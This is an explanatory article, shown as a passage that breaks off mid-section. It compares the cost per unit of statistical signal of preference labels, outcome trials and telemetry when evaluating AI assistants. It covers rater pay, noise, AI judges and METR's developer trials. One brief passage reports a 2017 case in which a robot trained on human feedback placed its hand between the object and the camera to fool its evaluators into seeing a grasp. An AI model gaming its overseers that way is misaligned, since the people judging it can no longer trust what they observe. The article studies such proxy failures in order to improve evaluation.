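# The cost per unit of signal of preference labels, outcome trials and deployment telemetry

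## What are preference labels, outcome trials and telemetry, and what is a unit of signal?

Human feedback is information from people about how well an AI model serves them. Companies that build language models use it to train new versions and to decide which version to release. They gather it in three main ways. A *preference label* is one person's judgment of which of two model outputs is better. An *outcome trial* is a study in which people do a task with a model's help and researchers measure the result, such as success, time taken or errors. *Telemetry* is the record a deployed product keeps of what its users do, such as accepting an edit, rephrasing a request or pressing thumbs up. The *target outcome* is what the developer ultimately wants to improve, such as whether the user's task came out right. A *proxy* is any cheaper measurement that stands in for the target outcome.

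Suppose a developer has two versions of a coding assistant, A and B, and wants to know whether programmers get more of their tasks right with B. The developer can pay raters to compare the two versions' answers to the same requests. It can recruit programmers to complete tasks with each version, then check the finished code. Or it can release B to half of its users and log which of the assistant's edits users keep.

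### Who gives the feedback, and what they have seen by then

Raters judge earliest and on the least evidence. They read a request and two answers, then choose between them, often on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

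The designer of a comparison decides how much the rater sees. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an early demonstration of the method, had a person choose between pairs of short video clips. About 900 choices, which took that person less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. In another task, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, and the evaluators mistook this for a grasp. Code offers better evidence than a video clip because someone can run it. *BigCodeArena* (2025) instructs its AI judge, a language model that compares outputs in place of a person, to look first at what each program printed or displayed. *Copilot Arena* (2025) instead collects votes in the programmer's own editor, which shows two completions in random order. The programmer accepts one with a keystroke or ignores both. The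 programmer knows what the code is for, which a hired rater may not, but still chooses before the code has been used.

In an outcome trial, the evidence comes at the end of the task. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) reports that 20 of 22 programmers produced working code for a login task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, against 10 of 22 without it. Average times were 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without. *Code with Me or for Me* (2025) is closer to the comparison of A with B because it compares two kinds of assistant, a copilot that makes suggestions while the user types and an agent that does the task by itself. Even "time taken" needed two definitions. The researchers counted the whole session for the copilot, but for the agent they counted only the time the user spent inspecting its work and writing the next instruction.

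*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they already maintained. The tasks averaged two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one. Other developers typically reviewed the code before it entered the project, so by the time such a trial records a result, the programmer has seen the code run and has usually heard a colleague's objections to it.

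Users supply telemetry without answering questions. GitHub Copilot's logs count the suggestions that a user accepts, dismisses or ignores, and the characters still in place 30 seconds and 5 minutes after acceptance, according to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), by Microsoft's Code AI and VS Code teams. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes similar logs for Composer, the coding model in the code editor Cursor. These logs track whether the model's edits persist in the user's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up, and most of this data arrives within an hour of the edit.

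These users' behaviour is worth recording because they know the context and have a real stake in the answer, but it is hard to interpret. A user may delete a good edit after a change of plan, or keep a bad one because the bug won't appear until the following week. The Copilot teams warn that showing more suggestions can increase both acceptances and interruptions, so they don't rely on any single metric. They compare versions with *A/B tests*, experiments that give randomly chosen users different versions of the product, and run most of them for at least a week.

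The categories overlap because telemetry can record both preferences, such as a thumbs-up, and outcomes, such as a merged code change. Arena, a company that built its rankings on votes between pairs of answers, now ranks agents from logged sessions in which it assigns the models at random. One of its signals, "Task Completion", is how often users confirm that the job is done, and another compares praise with complaints. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) treats preference votes, naturally occurring feedback and retained code as different measurement settings that each capture part of the user's experience. An outcome from a log needs more care than one from a trial. Becker and colleagues defined their tasks before randomizing them because a count of merged changes can rise when programmers split the same work into smaller pieces.

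### Training and evaluation

A developer can use any of this feedback in two ways. The first is training, in which the feedback changes the model. A common method, which OpenAI used in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), relies on a *reward model*, a second model that reads a request and an answer and outputs one score. Engineers fit it to people's comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers B's answer to A's depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if B's score is one point higher, it is 73%. Fitting pushes the scores of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. The assistant then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant to produce answers that score well.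 Since the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", the assistant can also learn to produce things that raters liked by mistake. OpenAI therefore added a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Evaluation estimates how good a version of the model is, and how far off that estimate may be, without changing the model. For instance, it might estimate the share of tasks that programmers get right with version B minus the share they get right with version A. The same records can be used for training and evaluation. Cursor, for example, turns its logs into rewards and also uses them in A/B tests. But only evaluation produces an estimate with an error of a definite size, which makes it possible to calculate the cost of a given level of precision.

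### Variance, bias and mean squared error

Suppose programmers complete 60% of tasks correctly with A and 70% with B, but the developer does not know this. Each task scores 1 if the code is correct and 0 if not. *Variance* is the average squared distance of observations from their mean. For a score of 0 or 1 with success rate p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for A and 0.21 for B. One task with each version gives a very noisy estimate of the difference in success rates, with variance 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45 if the two results are independent.

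Averaging over n such pairs divides the variance by n. The square root of the result is the *standard error*, the typical size of the average's random error. With 100 pairs it is 6.7 percentage points, so a true gap of 10 points is hard to distinguish from chance. Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs, so with 400 pairs it is 3.4 points.

By the same arithmetic, the login study's 45-point gap has a standard error of about 12 points, which is small enough to show that Copilot helped. Two versions of one product usually differ by much less. Cursor reported a 2.28% improvement in how often edits persist, and a trial with 44 results would be far too small to detect a difference of that order.

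The n in these calculations is the number of independent observations, which can be far smaller than the number of rows in a dataset. In OpenAI's 2022 work, comparisons from the same labelling task were so strongly correlated that a reward model overfitted after one pass through the shuffled data. The Copilot teams average nearly all their metrics within each user before comparing versions, so that a very active programmer counts as one observation rather than many.

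*Bias* is the systematic gap between a proxy and the target outcome. In a study by Becker and colleagues, developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their working time by 20%, but their recorded times were 19% longer with AI. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is a historical result. As a proxy for recorded time, the developers' estimate had a bias of 39 percentage points. Surveying more developers like them would have made the estimate more precise without reducing this bias.

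The two kinds of error add up in a simple way. An estimate misses the truth by a random amount, which averages to zero over many repetitions of the study, plus the bias, which is the same every time. Square the total miss and take the average. The cross term vanishes, because the random part averages to zero, and what remains is

mean squared error = variance / n + bias²

More labels shrink variance / n. They do nothing to bias².

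### The price of a unit of signal

A *unit of signal* is a fixed amount of precision about the target outcome, where precision means one divided by variance. To bring the variance of an average down to some target, a developer needs n = variance / target observations, and the bill is price × variance / target. The target is the same whichever kind of feedback the developer buys. What differs between them is

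cost per unit of signal = price per observation × variance per observation

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) uses the same product, the price of an expensive rating times its variance, as the baseline for its study of mixtures of cheap and expensive ratings. When success is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, one unit is very little information, and a standard error of 5 percentage points requires 400 units.

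The variance has to be on the scale of the target outcome, so preference labels must be converted to that scale. Suppose the developer has learned from past versions that a version with a task success rate 10 percentage points higher gets 55% of the vote instead of 50%. To estimate the difference in task success, the developer must double the vote share's excess over 50%, which quadruples the variance. A single vote in a close contest has a variance of 0.25, which becomes 1.0 after conversion.

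At hypothetical prices of $2 for a label and $200 for a pair of tasks, one with each version, a unit of signal costs $2 × 1.0 = $2 from labels and $200 × 0.45 = $90 from the trial. Labels are then 100 times cheaper per observation but only 45 times cheaper per unit of signal.

That advantage can disappear even if the price stays the same. If raters hardly notice whether code works, a 10-point difference in success rate might move the vote by only half a point. The developer then has to multiply the lead by 20, which raises the variance per label to 100. At $2 per label, a unit of signal costs $200, more than twice as much as from the trial. A developer can therefore learn very little from the price per label alone about which kind of feedback is cheap.

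All of this assumes that the labels are unbiased. If the attentive raters also like B's longer explanations enough to add 4 points to its vote regardless of what the code does, the bias is 8 points on the scale of task success.

| Labels | Cost | Variance / n | Bias² | Typical error (root of the sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $200 | 0.0100 | 0.0064 | 12.8 points |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0064 | 8.6 points |
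| 10,000 | $20,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0064 | 8.1 points |
| 100,000 | $200,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0064 | 8.0 points |

The last $180,000 improves the estimate by about a tenth of a point. An unbiased trial reaches a typical error of 8 points with about 70 pairs of tasks, which cost $14,000, and it keeps improving as more pairs are added. On a small budget the labels are still better value, since $2,000 pays for only ten pairs of tasks, which give a typical error of 21 points. Cost per unit of signal is therefore a fair measure of price as long as variance / n is large compared with bias². In this example, that stops being true after a few hundred dollars, and more spending on a biased signal then barely improves the estimate of the target outcome.

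Survey statisticians express the same ceiling as an *effective sample size*, which *Missing data as data* defines as the size of the simple random sample that would have the same mean squared error. It can be far smaller than the number of responses. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of vaccine uptake in India in 2021 with figures from the country's vaccination portal. The survey with a median of 25,000 responses was off by 37% on average, and the one with a median of 2,700 was off by 14%.

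Bias that affects two versions equally doesn't distort a comparison between them. If raters overrate both A and B by 15 points, the difference between their scores is still correct. But raters' preference for long explanations skews the comparison toward B, which writes longer ones.

A high price does not guarantee a small bias either. When METR (2026), the research group behind the trial by Becker and colleagues, repeated the experiment with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The tasks where AI would have helped most were therefore often missing. Newly recruited developers were 4% faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 15% faster to 9% slower, and METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. More tasks chosen in the same way would have narrowed that interval without reducing the bias.

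## What does a preference label cost, and how much does it tell?

The $2 label in the example above was hypothetical. Real prices range from about $1 to several hundred dollars per label, mainly because a rater can choose between two short chat answers in under a minute but may need more than an hour to compare two professional documents.

### Pay and the vendor's share

Advertisements for people to rate AI outputs typically offered $25 to $120 an hour in early December 2026, with a median of $50, according to the job board AITraining.jobs (*Technical Interviewer, AI Expert at Weekday, $50–$60/hr*). The median for evaluating code was $60, according to the same board's *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026). Generalists can earn similar rates. Mercor's listing *Generalist (Must own MacBook)* offers $50 to $60 to graduates with two or three years' experience. Specialists can earn far more. PYMNTS's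 *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports offers of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for physicists and up to $120 for software engineers.

Academic studies pay less. Raters on the crowd-work site Prolific earned about $18 an hour for *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) and $8.23 for *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges on long videos. Rates also vary a lot within one field. In AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the median offer for software and IT roles is $30 on one platform and $110 on another. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in country and required skills, but a high rate is weak evidence of good labels.

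Developers often buy labels through a vendor, which recruits and manages the raters. Mercor, one of the largest, had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, as The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported. A Chinese summary of that report by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, says Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so customers pay about $1.50 for each dollar the contractors receive.

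Mercor's gross margin was 33% in the second quarter, which leaves about two-thirds of revenue for direct costs, mainly contractor pay. Its revenue in June was running at $2 billion a year, or $5.5 million a day, and two-thirds of that is $3.7 million. This is close to its reported spending on contractors. By August the company was paying its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). Mercor expects its gross margin to rise to 46% next year, which would mean billing clients about $1.85 per dollar of pay if contractors remain its main direct cost.

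### Minutes per comparison and the price of a label

*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45 seconds per choice between two answers, a rough figure because only five annotators worked in that condition. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports about seven minutes (419 seconds) when annotators had to read a difficult question and two long answers drawn from a source document. The slowest comparisons, averaging over an hour each, were in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test based on real work from 44 occupations, in which professionals compared finished products such as spreadsheets and slide decks.

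Developers pay for some rating time that yields no usable label. In *PlaylistEval*, 10% of the items were attention checks, trivial questions that expose careless raters. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which collected preferences between personalized answers, discarded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed checks or odd behaviour. A developer who loses labels at both rates pays for about 1.3 comparisons per usable label. The table combines these figures, with $120 an hour for the expert.

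| | Two short chat answers | Two long answers with a source document | Two expert documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per comparison | 45 seconds | 7 minutes | 1 hour |
| Hourly pay | $50 | $50 | $120 |
| Rater's pay per comparison | $0.63 | $5.82 | $120 |
| Price including the vendor's share | $0.94 | $8.73 | $180 |
| Price per usable label | $1.24 | $11.48 | $237 |
| Three usable labels on the same pair | $3.72 | $34 | $710 |

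If an attorney charged $400 an hour, the expert label would cost about $790. The cost adds up over many labels. Patwardhan and colleagues took three outputs from each model on each of 220 tasks and had three people grade every output, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At $180 each, that would be about $356,000 per model. They don't report what they spent, but they list cost as a limitation.

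Lambert describes a small contract for training data as about $500,000 over six weeks, with weekly deliveries. At the prices in the table, that would buy roughly 400,000 labels on short answers, 44,000 on long ones or 2,100 on expert documents. The number of usable labels is probably lower, since teams tend to throw away more of the early batches while they and the vendor settle the instructions. Training works best with comparisons of outputs from the current family of models, so labels become less useful with age and a developer has to keep buying new ones.

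### The information in one comparison

The Bradley-Terry model, which the previous section introduced as a way to fit reward models, also shows how much a vote reveals. If d is B's score minus A's, the probability that a rater prefers B is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

A gap of 4.6, for instance, gives 99%. In *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026) write the model with an extra term for the advantage of being shown in a particular position. They also point out that the model can give biased rankings when preferences are circular, as when people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce that pattern.

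A vote is either 0 or 1, so its variance is p(1 − p). Converting that variance to the scale of d works like the earlier conversion from vote share to task success: divide it by the square of the rate at which p rises with d. For this formula the rate is also p(1 − p). One vote therefore measures d with variance

p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p)]² = 1 / [p(1 − p)]

Precision is one divided by variance, so a vote carries p(1 − p) units of information, called *Fisher information*, about the gap d. This is highest at an exact tie, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.09 when 90% of raters prefer B and to 0.01 when 99% do. Measuring d with a standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 votes near a tie but about 2,500 when B wins 99% of the time. Votes that lopsided are of little use for measuring the size of the gap, because B would win nearly every time whether d was 4 or 5, but a handful of them is enough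 to show which answer is better.

### Random errors and disagreement

Raters misread answers, get tired and click the wrong button. Suppose a fraction e of labels flips at random. The observed share for B becomes e + (1 − 2e)p, so it rises with d only (1 − 2e) times as fast as the true share p. Near a tie, the variance of a vote stays close to 0.25, so the information per label is multiplied by (1 − 2e)². With 15% flips this factor is 0.49, and the developer needs about twice as many labels. With 30% flips, the developer needs about six times as many. When most raters agree, each label carries less information to begin with, and flips remove a larger share of it. If 90% of raters would prefer B, 15% flips remove about three-quarters of the information.

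In the coding example, a programmer who earns $60 an hour and takes seven minutes per comparison now supplies a usable label for about $14. If a 10-point gain in task success still moves careful raters' votes by 5 points, a unit of signal also costs $14. If 15% of the labels then flip at random, the cost doubles to $28.

Agreement between raters gives a rough estimate of e. If two raters are trying to report the same right answer and each independently flips the label with probability e, they agree with probability a = (1 − e)² + e². Rearranging gives (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1, so the share of information that survives can be calculated directly from the agreement rate. A flip rate of 15% corresponds to 74.5% agreement.

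Measured agreement is often close to that. The experts in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time. If every comparison is a two-way choice, 18% of their labels would be flipped, and the labels would keep 42% of the information. CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement. With two equally popular options, it equals 2a − 1, so their labels would keep 47% of the information. In the table, an expert label costs 20 times as much as a label on a long answer and seems to be about as noisy, but the extra money buys an opinion on work that a generalist could not judge at all.

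But these figures overstate the random error, because some disagreement reflects real differences in preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes the usual assumption that a label is a random draw from the preferences of a whole population. If 70% of users prefer B, two faultless raters will agree only 58% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model already allows for that variation in p, so treating it as flipped labels would count it twice. However, agreement does not detect mistakes that raters share. If they all like long answers, they will agree more often.

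Asking the same person twice rules out differences in taste between raters as a source of disagreement. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. If every change were due to independent random errors, that would imply an error rate of about 20% per label. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least 5 points, and some people may have had no firm preference. Even so, much of the variation in preference labels seems to come from individual raters answering inconsistently.

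The noise in a label depends at least as much on the question as on the rater. *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, checks work against specific criteria, such as a correct computed value or a required field. Human experts gave the same verdict 99.8% of the time. In *PlaylistEval*, where the designers had a right answer in mind for each pair and underlined the differences, the agreement coefficient was 0.78. Narrow questions remove most of the noise, but they cover only the qualities that someone thought to list.

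Developers also screen raters and collect several labels per pair. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on image preferences, required annotators to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, then had 9 to 19 people judge each pair in the main set. Labeling the same pair repeatedly is often a poor use of an evaluation budget. If 15% of labels are flipped, the majority of three raters is wrong 6% of the time and carries 77% of the information in one perfect label. A single label carries 49%, so labeling three different pairs once each yields 3 × 49% = 147% for the same rating cost.

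Labeling the same pair several times makes more sense if the answers were expensive to produce, or if the developer needs a reliable label for each pair, for example to test an AI judge. *HPSv3* trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' choice exceeded 95%. This removes uncertain labels from a training set, but in an evaluation it would discard the close comparisons and exaggerate the difference between versions. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) instead keeps the fraction of raters who chose each answer, which preserves their disagreement in the data.

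### Rankings, strength of preference and choice of pairs

Raters spend much of their time reading, so ranking several outputs together can yield more comparisons for the same effort. A person who ranks four outputs reads each one once and produces six pairs. Comparing each pair separately would require reading each output three times. The graders in *GDPval* ranked two or more pieces of work in one sitting to make this kind of comparison.

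Six pairs from one ranking carry less information than six separate votes. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking already implies that A beats C. The pairs also share outputs, so an unusually bad answer loses all its comparisons, and those losses are weak evidence of how the model usually performs. This is one reason for the correlation between pairs that made OpenAI's reward model overfit in 2022.

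If m comparisons each have variance v and any two have correlation ρ, their average has variance

(v / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

*GDPval* has nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model in total. If the correlation between comparisons on the same task were 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration, the nine would provide as much information as 2.6 independent comparisons, and the 1,980 as much as about 580. An error bar calculated as if all 1,980 were independent would be too narrow by almost half.

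Detailed feedback can be worth more than extra pairs. CH-Wang and colleagues asked annotators to mark the passages they liked or disliked and say why, which took 455 seconds instead of 419. A model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite formed a new training pair with the version before it. This yielded about ten pairs instead of one, for 9% more annotation time.

The researchers trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on the results and had people compare the outputs. Training on the rewrites beat training on ordinary preference pairs by 169 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 73% of comparisons. Nearly all of the gain remained when the researchers cut the number of rewritten pairs to match the ordinary set, so it came from what the annotators had pointed out and hardly depended on the number of pairs. The human evaluation had only 263 comparisons, so the size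 of the gain is uncertain.

Raters can also say how strongly they prefer an answer. In the Bradley-Terry model, a rater in effect perceives the gap d plus random noise and reports only whether the sum is positive or negative. A rater who could report the perceived gap exactly would supply 1/3 of a unit of information, whatever the size of the gap. That is a third more than a plain vote supplies at a tie, and almost four times as much when raters prefer one answer 90% of the time. Real five-point scales capture less than this, partly because "much better" means different things to different people. In the small timing study, a comparison took 53 seconds with a five-point scale and 45 with a plain choice, so for close pairs the extra information may barely make up for the extra time. Lambert notes that teams often reduce the answers to a simple win or loss before fitting the reward model, which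 discards all the extra information.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* instead used preference strength as a filter, testing models only on the "much better" pairs because "slightly better" choices were very unstable when people repeated them. This limits the advice to buy labels on close pairs. In theory those labels carry the most information, but only if raters can tell the answers apart.

The choice of opponent can matter more than any of this. *GDPval* compares every model's work with a human professional's. To compare two models this way, a developer has to estimate each one's gap from the human and subtract. Near parity, with the labels split between the two models, this takes four times as many labels as comparing the models directly. The human baseline is informative in itself, but a developer who only wants to choose between two versions is better off comparing their answers with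 each other.

Within a set of requests, a developer learns more per label by skipping pairs whose result is predictable. Frauen and colleagues derive a rule for choosing which comparisons to buy so that the confidence intervals on the models' scores are as narrow as the budget allows. Every pair must have some chance of being selected, and the estimate must correct for differences in those chances. Without that correction, a developer who bought only closely matched pairs would conclude that all its versions were about equally good.

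### AI judges as a cheaper substitute

An AI judge can choose between two short answers for less than a thousandth of the $1.24 that a human label costs. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 400 comparisons that people had already labelled. The best set-up asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-priced Google model, to judge each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. It matched the human label 71% of the time and cost about $0.001 per comparison. Claude Sonnet 4 with the same method matched 69.5% of the time and cost about $0.015.

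People disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with them should be compared with how often they agree among themselves. The automated grader for *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, only 5 points less than the experts agreed with one another. Under the random-flip model, this means that 25% of the grader's labels are flipped, against 18% of an expert's, so a label from the grader carries a little over half as much information as one from an expert. If all the grader's errors were random, buying twice as many of its labels would make up the difference at almost no cost.

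How closely AI judges agree with people depends heavily on the question. On the objective criteria in *MKA*, the AI grader agreed with experts 96% of the time. Judges do worse on tone and taste. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), people agreed with each other 90% of the time on whether a reply was too flattering, while Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with them 70% of the time. Each figure is based on only 20 replies. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Llama-3.3-70B gave personalized answers an average rating of 4.0, while people gave them 3.2, and the correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.38.

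On some questions, even people find it hard to match the labels. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton, tests whether models can tell which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Anthropic estimates that researchers themselves match the test's labels 77% of the time, although the test's designers looked for cases where people agree. A judge as good as an experienced researcher would therefore miss about 21 of the test's 92 pairs.

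But many of a judge's errors are systematic. Soumik gave the judges pairs with the same content, one with headings and bullet points and the other in plain prose. On a sample of 30 such pairs, four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. Three judges favoured padded answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward concise ones. The order of the answers made almost no difference in that study, but the judges in *PlaylistEval* favoured one position and the human raters did not.

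The formatting bias could easily exceed the real difference between A and B. If A and B were equally good but only B formatted its answers, a judge that chose the formatted answer 84% of the time would favor B by 34 points more than an even split. A thousand comparisons would cost about a dollar and produce this wrong result with a standard error of just over 1 point.

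## What does it cost to watch people do the task?

Good formatting does not make a program run correctly, so it cannot bias a trial that tests the finished code. But each result usually requires a person to work for an hour or more, and then someone has to check the work.

### From recruitment to a result

The developer first has to find people who resemble the product's users. When Becker and colleagues recruited experienced open-source programmers for their 2025 trial, 51 people expressed interest, about 20 were suitable and 16 took part. They were paid $150 an hour, including for up to five hours each of onboarding, check-in calls and an exit interview.

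Next, the developer needs tasks. The programmers in that trial brought their own, mostly bug fixes and new features for projects they had worked on for five years on average. Such tasks are realistic but vary widely. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, instead had every participant build the same small web game, a variant of tic-tac-toe, which makes the results easy to compare but limits them to one kind of work.

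Assigning people or tasks to a version at random costs almost nothing. Keeping participants to their assignment is harder, especially if some of them have to work without AI. Becker and colleagues examined 54 recordings of tasks where they had banned AI and found that it was used in 3. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, warns that people in a no-AI group may encounter AI through ordinary search engines or use it after hours. Balepur and colleagues avoided a ban by giving their comparison group a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets of code. The problem is easier for a developer comparing versions A and B, because every participant gets an assistant and doesn't need to know which version it is.

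Most of the money pays for the time people spend on the tasks. The 246 tasks in the 2025 trial took two hours each on average, which cost $300 in pay per task. Onboarding and interviews added at most $49 per task, so one observation cost up to about $350 and the whole trial up to $86,000, not counting the researchers' time.

Scoring can take little effort if the outcome is time. The programmers reported their own hours, and the researchers checked these against screen recordings. On the same subset of tasks, the two methods gave almost identical estimates of AI's effect. Quality takes more effort to score. Balepur and colleagues split the requirements for the game into 15 rules and had an AI judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, check each program against them. On a sample of 20 programs, the judge's scores agreed almost perfectly with a human scorer's.

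Work without such a checklist still needs an expert to check it. If a programmer earns $60 for a one-hour task and a reviewer at the same rate takes 40 minutes to check it, an observation costs $100. A pair of tasks then costs $200, the same as the hypothetical figure in the coding example. At the prices of the 2025 trial, a pair would cost $700.

### How many results a trial needs

Before the trial starts, the developer has to decide how small a difference it wants to be able to detect. Call this difference Δ, and let σ_A² and σ_B² be the variances of a single result with each version. If all results are independent, the number needed with each version is

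n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ_A² + σ_B²) / Δ²

Researchers usually set z₁ to 1.96, which gives a 5% chance of finding a "significant" difference when the versions are equally good. They usually set z₂ to 0.84, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size Δ. This second probability is the *power* of the trial. With these values, Δ is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. An estimate counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. When the true difference is Δ, the extra 0.84 leaves only a 20% chance that random error will bring the estimate below that threshold.

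In the coding example, the variances add up to 0.45 and the true gap is 10 percentage points. The developer therefore needs 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 tasks with each version. At $200 per pair, these cost about $71,000. Detecting a gap of 2 points would take 25 times as many tasks and cost about $1.8 million.

### Differences between people and between tasks

Results from the same person are correlated, because a strong programmer will do well on most tasks. If the correlation is 0.2 and each person does ten tasks, all with the same version, the variance is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, by the formula applied earlier to *GDPval*. The developer therefore needs 2.8 times as many tasks.

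The developer can avoid this by having each person do five tasks with A and five with B. A programmer's general skill then raises or lowers both averages equally, so it cancels out when the developer subtracts one from the other. The remaining variance is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 times that of independent results. The table shows what each design would cost in the coding example, at $100 per task plus $100 to recruit and train each person.

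| Design | People | Tasks | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task per person | 706 | 706 | $141,000 |
| Ten tasks per person, all with the same version | 198 | 1,980 | $218,000 |
| Ten tasks per person, five with each version | 57 | 570 | $63,000 |

The cheapest design assumes that working with A does not change how people later work with B, and that B helps everyone by a similar amount. If B helps beginners much more than experts, the average depends on who is in the trial, and more tasks from the same 57 people will not fix that.

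Tasks vary too. A ten-minute fix and a four-hour feature produce very different times no matter who does them. Becker and colleagues dealt with this by asking the programmers, before the coin flip, how long each task would take without AI. They then fitted the equation

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast) + error

where AI is 1 if the programmer could use it and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β measures the effect of AI among tasks with the same forecast. If forecasts have a correlation of r with results, this adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − r². The programmers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. If the correlation is similar for logarithms, the adjustment removed about 36% of the variance, which is worth as much as running over 50% more tasks.

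The adjustment also corrected for chance differences in difficulty, since the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder. A simple comparison of average times would have given a slowdown of 34% instead of 19%.

### METR's trials with programmers

The 95% confidence interval around that 19% slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. Before the trial, the programmers predicted that AI would save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they estimated that it had saved 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine learning specialists 38%. The programmers were wrong about the direction of the average effect, but their forecasts were still useful for ranking tasks because they were fairly good at telling which ones suited AI. On tasks where they had predicted a saving of at least a third, AI did not slow them down.

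The $86,000 bought little precision. The interval's width implies a standard error of about 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, so the trial had 80% power only for effects of roughly 20% or more. It also implies that times typically varied by a factor of about 1.9, even among tasks with the same forecast. With that much variation, a developer would need about 2,300 tasks with each of two versions to detect a 5% difference in time between them, at a cost of $1.6 million.

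A pair of tasks, one done with AI and one without, has a variance of about 0.76 on this scale, so at $700 per pair, a unit of signal costs about $530. This isn't directly comparable with the $90 in the coding example, because that figure was for a success rate rather than the logarithm of time.

Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 programmers, ten of them from the first trial, and collected results on more than 800 tasks. The returning programmers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. But reluctance to work without AI had become a serious problem. Many participants held tasks back, some potential recruits refused to take part, and one programmer completed none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI condition. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to measure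 how long each task took.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. If tasks again took two hours, this reduced the pay per task from $300 to $100. But METR thinks the lower rate probably discouraged some people from joining. The sample was therefore probably less representative.

As an alternative, METR considered having each person work either with or without AI for the whole trial. Participants would have less reason to pick tasks to suit the rules, but the trial would lose the savings from testing each person under both conditions. People who dislike working without AI would also be even less likely to join.

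In November 2026, METR tested a design in which every participant uses AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants received either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, both made by Anthropic, and had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that others reached in eight hours with Opus 4.6, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

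This solves several problems, because nobody has to give up AI or gets to choose the task. It also tests whether a new model is better than the last one, which is usually what a developer wants to know. But each observation takes a full working day, which costs $1,200 at METR's 2025 rate, and all the results come from a single script.

### Medical decisions and laboratory work

Trials cost much less when the task is short and anyone can do it. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave them written descriptions of medical problems. Participants chose what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they suspected. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they normally would,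 usually a web search.

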